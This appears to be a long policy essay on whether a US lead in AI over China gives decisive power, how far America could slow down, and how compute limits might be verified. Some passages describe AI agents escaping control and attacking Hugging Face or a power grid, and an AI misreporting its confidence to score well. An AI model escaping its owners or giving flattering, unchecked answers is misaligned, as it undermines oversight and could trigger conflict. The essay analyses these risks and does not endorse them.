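To dominate China through a cyberattack, a rival would have to disable almost all of China's nuclear forces. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 600 warheads in 2024. If an attack stopped 99 percent of them, six would remain, and each could destroy much of a city. The attacker would also be risking its own cities on an untested plan, because rehearsing on the real system could expose it.

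One of the five problems in Mitre and Predd's RAND paper, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), is that advanced AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not respond in kind. But they note that technological breakthroughs have rarely produced such weapons, nuclear weapons being an exception. They also think an organisation's ability to adopt a technology usually matters more than inventing it first, much as Ding argues about whole economies.

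### Weapons and industry

A model can design a missile, but people still have to build and test it, and soldiers have to learn to use it. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years, with four years for design, two for testing and four for building factories and training units. If AI made the design work ten times faster and changed nothing else, the weapon would still take 6.4 years, and even instant design would only reduce that to six.

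Factories take a long time to build and bring to full production, even in an emergency. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 but did not reach its target of one aircraft an hour until 1944. AI could shorten that time too, by planning production better and eventually by controlling robots. But the robots would also have to be made in factories, which need electricity.

These delays do not remove a lead. If both countries need six years to build a weapon, the one that starts six months earlier still finishes six months earlier. But a six-month lead in weapons is seldom decisive, and a rival that sees test flights or new factories has years to prepare a response. For a lead in AI to produce a victory as one-sided as the Gulf War, the whole process of building weapons would have to speed up, including the parts that happen outside a computer.

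Cheap drones are the most likely exception. Ukrainian engineers have changed their drones' software and parts within weeks, so better AI could quickly improve weapons that an army already has in large numbers. But China leads in mass production. It accounts for almost 30 percent of the world's manufacturing, nearly twice the American share, and installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Even if an American laboratory designed a better drone, China could still build more drones.

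Armies also need time to work out how to use the weapons they have. In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and some had thicker armour and better guns. Germany won partly because it had grouped its tanks into their own divisions, equipped them with radios, and trained crews to move fast.

Over a longer period, a country might not need better weapons if its economy became much larger than everyone else's. *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that a country could plausibly achieve this without conquering anyone. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the one that is a year ahead keeps the same percentage lead, but that lead widens if growth keeps accelerating, as it might once AI and robots can do most work.

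A rough calculation shows that the size of an AI leader's advantage depends heavily on how fast the technology spreads. If the United States, which produces a quarter of the world's output, grew by 30 percent a year and everyone else grew by 3 percent, it would produce half of the total in just under five years and 90 percent in about 14. But if the rest of the world also began growing by 30 percent a year after three years, the American share would stop rising at about 40 percent. That would make the United States very powerful, but it had an even larger share of the world's manufacturing after the Second World War and did not control the Soviet Union.

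Growth of 30 percent a year would be about three times as fast as China's in its best decades. It would also require vast supplies of metals, parts and energy, some of which rivals control. When China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in 2025, Ford had to shut a car factory in Chicago for a week. Robots need the same kind of magnets in their motors. A leader with enough warning could build its own supplies, but that would take time, which is another reason to expect industrial dominance to take a decade or more, if it comes at all.

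### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical test of decisive advantage lasted four years, from the first American nuclear explosion in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949. Throughout, the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city and its main rival did not.

Japan surrendered within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although historians disagree about how much was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet Union's entry into the war. The monopoly on the bomb also helped America bring its soldiers home. America cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million by 1947, while a much larger Soviet army remained in the middle of Europe. The bomb may have kept that army from moving west, but nobody knows whether Stalin wanted to send it there.

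The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not make the Soviet Union obey the United States. Stalin kept control of Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan in 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in 1948. That summer he blockaded West Berlin. President Harry Truman sent bombers to Britain of the type that had attacked Japan, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Truman got around the blockade by flying in food and coal.

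One reason is that the advantage was smaller than it looked. The United States had about 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. Dropping them all might not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. Truman also did not want to kill millions of people to prevent a danger that had not yet arrived, and this reluctance made his threats over smaller matters hard to believe.

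The American nuclear monopoly ended because Stalin gave a Soviet bomb the highest priority after Hiroshima, and because Soviet spies had obtained the American design, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, but they tested one the next month.

This history is strong evidence against the idea that the leader in a powerful technology automatically controls its rivals. It is weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner's version of the claim, because AI differs from the bomb in several ways.

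Unlike an atomic bomb, AI can help to design its successor. A government would also be more likely to use an AI advantage than a nuclear one, because AI is useful short of war. A president who would never bomb a city over a trade dispute might well approve a secret cyberattack. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas America had to make each bomb separately from scarce material.

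Other differences from 1945 make dominance harder for a country that leads in AI. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then with which to answer an attack, but China has hundreds. The whole world also saw what the bomb had done to Hiroshima. A government with a secret lead in AI could surprise its rival, but to frighten the rival into giving way, it would first have to prove what its AI could do, and the proof might show the rival how to defend itself.

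### Who would hold the power

Everything so far assumes that the leading AI does what its owner wants. If it doesn't, the country that built it may have no more power than anyone else. OpenAI owned the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack it. For the same reason, Mitre and Predd include AI systems that pursue their own aims among their five problems.

An AI can spoil its owner's plans without rebelling. Suppose a president is considering a strike to disarm a nuclear rival, and advisers ask an AI whether it has found all the rival's submarines. It answers that it is 99.9 percent sure, but nobody can check the answer without starting the war. If training has taught the AI to give answers that score well, whether or not they are true, the figure may be worthless. Models also tend to be weakest at judgments that nobody can check, as METR and Baig et al.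 found in lower-stakes settings.

A cautious government would therefore attack only if it trusted its AI on the questions where trust is hardest to establish. A reckless government might attack without that trust, and if the strike failed, both countries would be far worse off. The AI lead would then have made the world more dangerous without giving the leading country any power.

The government might not own even a perfectly obedient AI. American companies own the frontier models and employ the people who know how to run them. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw two models in June, but stopping a company from using its model is easier than making it use the model against another country. The government would have to persuade the company, take it over or build a comparable system itself, and any of these would use up some of the lead.

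### Evidence for and against each step

Some of these questions will become easier to answer over the next few years. The table lists results that should change people's minds.

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Several laboratories improve much faster with the same compute, including on work that people have to judge | The speed-up fades once companies have used up a backlog of human ideas |
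| The leading country pulls away | Its lead in models grows, in months, for two or three years | Followers get a similar speed-up within a year |
| Hacking gives lasting power | New models keep breaking into up-to-date, well-defended systems faster than their owners can repair them | New models find fewer and fewer serious flaws in software that earlier ones have checked |
| AI transforms weapons and industry | The time from design to mass production falls from years to months | Shortages of power, parts or test sites keep growth close to its old rate |
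| The leader can disarm a nuclear rival | It can reliably track the rival's submarines and mobile launchers | The rival can restore its deterrent by adding missiles, decoys or hiding places |
| The leader controls its AI | Outside evaluators can predict how a model will behave in situations it has not met | Developers keep discovering serious misbehaviour only after it happens |

The public will probably see the evidence on research and hacking first. Navies keep their ability to track submarines secret, so outsiders may have to infer it from what governments do. If Chinese leaders came to doubt that their missiles would survive an attack, they might build many more or prepare to launch them at the first warning. But they could do either for other reasons. China was already expanding its nuclear forces before anyone had built a model that could find a flaw in HAWK.

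## How much could the United States slow down and stay ahead?

A government that wanted to use part of its AI lead to make AI safer would need to know how long the lead is. Trump said in January 2026 that America was leading China "by a lot", and in August that it was "way ahead of number two", according to Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). Tuquero's PolitiFact fact-check, *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (2026), rated the January claim half true. Experts thought Chinese models were only a few months behind, although the American lead in chips was commanding.

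### Measuring the lead in models

Sacks put the lead at six to nine months in June 2026, as Moriarty reported. By December it was three months, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). Raschka took the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and looked for the first day on which the public could use a proprietary model that scored at least as well on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That day came 93 days before 3 December, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

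The gap had been only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and it grew by a day every day after that. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot's customers could use the model from 23 October, and counting from then, the gap was 52 days. A lead measured this way shrinks suddenly when the follower releases a model and then grows until the next one, so estimates a few weeks apart can differ a lot.

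The estimates also differ because they cover different skills. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models were four months behind on average in the first part of 2026, on an index that combines many tests. In hacking, the gap was six to seven months in October (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, close to the best closed models of April, while the leading models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests. The British government's AI Security Institute found a slightly smaller gap in hacking of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

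A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and used them to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

Public tests may make the followers look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are secret. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

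All these measurements compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. They are a reasonable substitute because the best open models are Chinese. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. But Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models proprietary. If so, the true gap could be smaller. American companies also have unreleased models, which could make it larger. Nobody outside the companies can say which effect is stronger.

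Most estimates put the United States three to nine months ahead. "By a lot" fairly describes its lead in chips, but not in models.

### Chips, smuggling and distillation

*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The shortage limits what Chinese companies can sell. In July, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing power, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

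The United States has seven times as many chips as China but leads by only a few months in models, partly because several American companies share those chips and use many of them to serve customers. Chinese companies also use more American computing power than a count by country suggests. Anthropic's paper on 2028 mentions reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which would not count as China's. It also mentions that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If a server with eight advanced chips costs about $400,000, those servers would hold about 50,000 chips.

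Distillation also shortens the American lead. Anthropic, one of the companies being copied, says Chinese laboratories have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. A laboratory that distils another's model avoids much of the expensive trial and error, but it has to wait until it can use that model, so Chinese progress depends partly on American progress.

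### What a lead of three, six or nine months allows

Suppose, to begin with, that there is no copying, that China advances at a constant pace, and that America has been advancing at the same pace. If American companies stop completely, a lead of L months lasts L months. If they continue at half speed, the gap closes by half a month every month, so the lead lasts 2L months. At a fraction s of full speed, it lasts

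L / (1 − s) months.

| American lead | Full stop | Half speed | Three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

A partial slowdown can last longer than a full stop, but it does not delay AI any further. In 12 months at half speed, American companies would make six months' worth of progress, which would leave them six months behind their old schedule, the same as if they had stopped for six months. A lead of L months allows at most L months of delay, however the country spreads it out. Half speed may still be better, because safety researchers would have newer models to study.

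Estimates of the lead are uncertain by months, so a cautious government would plan to keep part of it. If it thought the lead was six months and wanted to keep at least three, it could delay by up to three months. If the true lead was only three months, that delay would leave it level with China.

Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days after each significantly more capable model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in early June, Fable 5.1 at the start of September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, about 11 weeks apart. If research stopped during each wait, adding 60 to 90 days to those intervals would roughly halve the company's speed, and a three-month lead would last about six months.

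Research would continue during such a wait, however. Lifland expects the wait to delay the full automation of AI research by two months, which even a three-month lead would cover. His estimates for white-collar work are longer, but a six-month lead would cover them.

One model suggests that a modest cap on the computing power companies use for research would shrink the US lead by less than the size of the cap implies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, it would last 22.1 months if companies halved the share of computing power they gave to research. The delay is only about four months because companies' total computing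 power keeps growing, and because a company has to quadruple its research computing power to double its speed. Gan chose these assumptions for illustration.

### If China is partly copying

If Chinese laboratories copy American models, a halt in the United States would slow them down too, because they would gradually run out of models to copy. The simple arithmetic leaves this out because it treats the two countries' progress as independent.

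Suppose a share c of China's present progress comes from copying, and that this part shrinks in proportion to the gap, while China's own research continues at a steady pace. If America stops completely, China needs

(L / c) × ln(1 / (1 − c)) months

to catch up, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| American lead | No copying | Half of progress copied | 80 percent copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.2 months | 6 months |
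| 6 months | 6 months | 8.3 months | 12.1 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 12.5 months | 18.1 months |

If much of China's progress came from copying, a six-month lead could allow a pause of about a year, the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Slowing to half speed looks even better. If copying accounted for 80 percent of China's progress, its own research would run at only a fifth of the old American pace, so it would never catch up with the United States at half speed. A six-month lead would shrink to a little over two months of progress at the old American pace and stay there.

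Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets almost the same result from a more detailed model, in which AI speeds up research and computing power keeps growing. In his example, China is six months behind, gets 81 percent of its initial progress by copying the leader, and needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. Gan took the six and 12 months from the AI Futures Project and calculated the 81 percent to fit them, so the example does not show that 81 percent is right. The six and 12 months are also judgements. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months and thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

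Nobody has measured the true share. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, against 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A laboratory that only copied OpenAI would struggle to outscore it. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher than Kimi, so Kimi's developer could still have copied from several companies. A government planning a slowdown would be unwise to rely on the right-hand column of the table.

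How long the United States could pause and stay ahead also depends on its lead in chips. In Gan's example, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Selling China more chips would therefore shorten the possible pause, as well as directly improving Chinese models.

### Racing to the precipice

A country can also use its lead to take more care without stopping. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how much care competitors would take if care slowed them down. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1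 − s.

A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ represents how much capability matters compared with safety, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions when μ is high.

Take two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its carelessness adds ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

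s = μ / (2e),

or when s is 1, if the formula gives more than 1.

If μ is 0.8 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. At an enmity of 0.4 or less, both teams take every precaution. With n teams, 2e becomes ne, so adding a third team at maximum enmity raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 73 percent.

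More surprisingly, knowledge is dangerous. For two teams and μ = 0.8, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 73% | 64% |
| Everyone's | 73% | 49% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the stronger team always wins, but it takes risks if the other team is close behind. Its safety level is its lead in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The United States and China are closest to this case, because companies publish their models' scores, although they hide some of their best models.

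Amodei's condition, that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead, follows similar logic. But the model also gives a reason to keep some of the lead, because the leader's level of safety shrinks to nothing as the lead does. American companies that paused for six months and lost their whole lead over Chinese ones would be under the most pressure to cut corners just as AI was becoming more dangerous. The pause would still have been worthwhile if the research done during it had made safety easier to achieve, which in the model means a higher μ.

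Reducing enmity helps whatever the size of the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a promise by the winner to give away part of its profits. If the winner gave half to causes the losers valued as highly as winning themselves, enmity would in effect halve. In the example above, that would reduce the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. Companies could make such a promise, but a government could hardly give away half of a military advantage.

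The model is very simple. Teams choose their safety level once and cannot adjust it in response to each other, and any disaster is total. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, which is only partly true.

### What safeguards cost in practice

Moonshot has provided an unusually clear example of the cost of a safeguard. It removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Kimi K3, released 14 weeks earlier, had scored 33 percent. If scores rose steadily between the two models, the safeguard set back Moonshot's progress in hacking by about 16 days. (Test scores rarely rise steadily, so this is only a rough guide.)

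The safeguard seems to have done little harm to the model's general ability. Willison reports that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its main index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Even with the safeguard, though, the model hacks far better than its predecessor. Removing dangerous material from training does suit open-weight models, because users who download the weights can easily remove a model's tendency to refuse requests. They could also retrain the model on the missing material, but that takes more work.

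American companies have generally used more safeguards than Chinese ones and have kept their lead. In tests by the Commerce Department's AI centre, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic, which cites these tests, adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. American companies also had far more computing power, so safeguards may have slowed them, but not enough to lose them the lead.

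The state laws now in force should cause even less delay, because they mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. Neither interrupts training, and the largest developers had published safety plans before any law required it. The cost is mainly staff. For example, a compliance team of 20 people at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for California's stricter duties, and a much smaller share for Anthropic or OpenAI.

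Stopping training altogether is more expensive, because companies have already promised to pay for the chips. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. A company that paused could recover some of the money by using those chips to serve customers, which is how one of the AI Futures Project's proposed pauses would work. Moonshot's experience in July suggests a good model can attract more customers than its developer has chips to serve.

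## Is China in the same race, and would it agree to slow?

American companies could stop alone only for as long as their lead lasted, which by most estimates is three to nine months. For a longer slowdown, China would have to slow too. Whether its leaders would agree depends partly on what they want from AI. Trump assumes they want to be the first to build the most powerful AI, but Chinese officials usually give priority to a different goal in their published plans.

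### What Chinese officials say they want

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published "AI Plus", a plan for spreading AI through the economy. It sets targets for the use of AI agents and devices with built-in AI to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but does not specify what these are percentages of. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. None of its targets concerns reaching human-level AI. Most of the plan is consistent with Ding's view that adoption matters more than being first.

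Xi put the same emphasis on practical uses when he spoke to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, in April 2025. He also called for China to become self-reliant in AI chips and software, and warned that AI brought unprecedented risks. That July he questioned whether every province needed to build up industries in AI, computing power and electric cars. His concern about building too many data centres suggests that he did not expect the first superintelligence to decide China's fate.

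China does want to lead, though. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But being the main centre is a matter of degree, like the market share that Sacks uses to define winning.

China set out its foreign policy on AI in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which it released in Shanghai three days after the White House published its own plan. Most of the 13 points concern infrastructure, open-source models, common standards and help for poorer countries. The point on safety calls for risk assessments, testing and sharing information about threats, but the plan sets no limit on how capable AI may become. Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could turn into an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation to prevent that. This would also suit China commercially, because it exports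 open-weight models and wants an end to American limits on chips.

China could have a secret project that its public plans do not mention, just as public American documents did not mention the Manhattan Project in 1943. But a Chinese equivalent would need many advanced chips, and China is short of them.

### What Chinese laboratories want

The heads of some Chinese AI companies are openly more ambitious than their government. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has told interviewers that his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. If these companies succeeded, China might have AGI or superintelligence without its leaders deciding to race for it.

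Analysts disagree about how far the Chinese state backs work on AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University have long argued that Beijing wants AGI and supports several routes to it, including robots and systems modelled on the brain. The Politburo called for attention to AGI in April 2023, but the Chinese term it used can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of a plan to build a machine that outdoes people at everything.

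The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from about mid-2025, takes the opposite view. It argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, have few or no military links, and focus on civilian uses. Officials in Beijing had heard the American claim that the first country to reach AGI would gain decisive power, but had probably not thought it through.

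The point about civilian companies is less reassuring than it sounds, because America's leading laboratories are civilian too, and Hegseth wants their newest models in military service within 30 days. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the Chinese army can use them even if the company has no ties to it. The essay is more persuasive on what Chinese leaders believe, since a government won't race for a decisive advantage unless it believes there is one to gain.

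China's chip purchases are better evidence of how long it expects the AI contest to last than anyone's statements are. Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, although it could buy them under licence, because it was trying to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He thought China's own chips were "probably many years behind". If Xi expected the contest to end in two or three years, he would want every H200 he could get, because giving up computing power now for independence later makes sense only in a long contest.

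Bessent has some interest in saying that the sales do little for China. Chinese companies have been renting and smuggling American chips, so they evidently want more computing power than they get under Beijing's policy. The Chinese state probably wants adoption and self-reliance, while a few Chinese companies want superintelligence. The state's priorities could change quickly if Xi came to agree with those companies.

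### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and AI came up each time. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), they agreed in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that such talks could help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses, which gives Chinese negotiators a reason to be guarded.

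The main agreement came during Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency, reports the same two results. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government continued to write "AI".

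In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Each government could use the channel to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models.

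A case like OpenAI's in July shows why that could help. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government and retaliate. A call within the hour could prevent that if the Americans knew what had happened and the Chinese believed them.

Neither government has publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also have not defined what counts as a serious incident. A government might hesitate to report an incident because a warning would reveal what its models can do. A channel helps only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call.

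Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". This would go further than the understanding Xi reached with Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The agreement is hard to assess because the main evidence for it is Bessent's description. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted AI to remain "always" under human control, but does not mention any agreement about military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Its effect depends largely on what "major" and "involved" mean, since an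 officer who approves an operation is involved in it even if a swarm of drones then chooses every target.

The dialogue comes without any commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump had not wanted even a dialogue while America was leading. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked reporters in September (Rugaber and colleagues). One reason to act is that a lead over China does not protect Americans from an accident in a Chinese laboratory, or from a Chinese general who misreads an accident in an American one.

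### How China has answered the call to slow down

ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), a report from Al Jazeera, says that Xi and Trump both rebuffed the American companies' request. But while Trump was calling the fears a hoax, Xi told him at the White House that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). Beijing then called the new dialogue an "important pathway", as Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports.

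Supporting human control of AI is easy and commits Xi to nothing in particular. But his remarks suggest he would be willing to discuss risks, which Trump has been reluctant to do.

Chinese leaders also have reason to distrust the request. Amodei, who made it, wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. In his November essay, he praised the White House for setting up the incident channel but also wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An official in Beijing may see this as a proposal for China to slow down and stay behind.

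Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, met Bengio and others in Beijing. In a statement that Hinton also signed, they proposed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Amodei's speed limit has much the same aim. Yao is influential, and Xi has praised his work, but Yao does not speak for the state.

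### What inspectors could count

If both governments wanted to slow down, each would need to count something to check that the other was complying. Advanced chips are a better choice than algorithms or ideas, which nobody can count, because few factories can make the chips and large numbers of them use a great deal of electricity.

One possible limit is 10^26 calculations for any single training run, the threshold in Biden's order. An Nvidia H100 chip does perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second in training, so about 29,000 of them would need 100 days to reach that limit. With cooling, they would use around 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 homes. An intelligence agency has a good chance of noticing a new site of that size.

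Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips in a known data centre were doing, because a company could use the same building for a forbidden training run or for answering customers' questions. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would check that snapshots from a sample of chips matched the record.

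The sample can be surprisingly small. If a forbidden run uses a share f of a country's chips, and inspectors pick k chips at random, they find at least one that took part with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k.

In a country with 3 million chips, a run on 29,000 of them uses about 1 percent. Inspectors who checked 300 chips would have a 95 percent chance of catching it. If the run used a tenth as many chips, the chance would fall to 26 percent, and inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips to raise it back to 95 percent.

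Snapshots are only one possibility. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six fairly independent methods of checking compliance, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for employees who report violations. Anyone cheating would have to defeat every method in use. But Baker and colleagues warned that many of the devices did not exist yet or had not faced a determined attacker. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre could also be spies, so the equipment would have to confirm what a chip was doing without revealing the model.

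### Where inspection could fail

Random sampling works only for chips that the inspectors know about. American prosecutors say smugglers diverted servers to China. Those servers would hold about 50,000 advanced chips, enough to finish the 10^26 run in two months. An agreement would therefore have to begin by counting existing chips, and any that had gone missing before the count would remain a worry for years.

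Better methods would also weaken the limit over time. If researchers cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, roughly as they have with language models, then after three years about 1,100 chips could do the work of 29,000 and fit in an ordinary office building. Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but inspectors would soon have to check universities and hospitals. MIRI has already drafted a treaty that would require countries to register any group of more than about 16 H100s.

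A limit on training may miss the most important activity. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and from AI agents that do research, and both use chips in a similar way to serving customers. A lab could keep every training run below the limit and still make rapid progress by running a million agents.

Arms control offers precedents for both success and failure. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, America and the Soviet Union each let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile factories. Missiles are large and have one use. Biology is closer to AI, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Negotiators later spent a decade on an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001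 (Ryan, 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*).

Ryan rightly concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections early and that rivals must be included, because inspections only among democracies would miss much of the risk. But the 2001 case shows that the United States can also be the one that refuses. American officials objected partly because inspectors might expose companies' secrets, and AI companies have far more valuable secrets to protect.

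### If one side cheated

Inspections need not be perfect if cheating brings slow gains. Suppose that both countries stop developing AI when America is six months ahead, but China secretly continues with a tenth of its chips. Gan assumes that a laboratory needs four times the computing power to go twice as fast. On that assumption, the secret project would advance at about 32 percent of China's normal speed and need 19 months to reach the level where America stopped, which gives inspectors time to find it. Inspectors would have less time if the hidden AI began to speed up its own research.

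China would have more to fear from American cheating. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power, so a tenth of its chips would equal roughly 70 percent of China's total. A hidden American project would therefore start ahead and could move almost as fast as China's whole industry does now.

Both governments would have to decide in advance how to respond to a suspected violation. Either could demand an inspection within days, and resume training if the other refused. The threat to resume training is believable because it is easy to carry out, as long as companies have kept their chips and staff together. It is also much less dangerous than sabotaging the other country's data centres, but one false alarm could restart the race.

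### Why China might agree, and what it might want

A country that is behind can have good reasons to want a mutual slowdown. If China keeps racing, it will probably lose to the United States, which has far more chips, and if Aschenbrenner is right that leading in AI gives decisive power, losing would be a disaster. A slowdown would postpone that danger. It would also protect China from losing control of AI, which should especially alarm a ruling party so concerned with control. China's main plan is to spread AI through its economy, and it could keep doing that with existing models.

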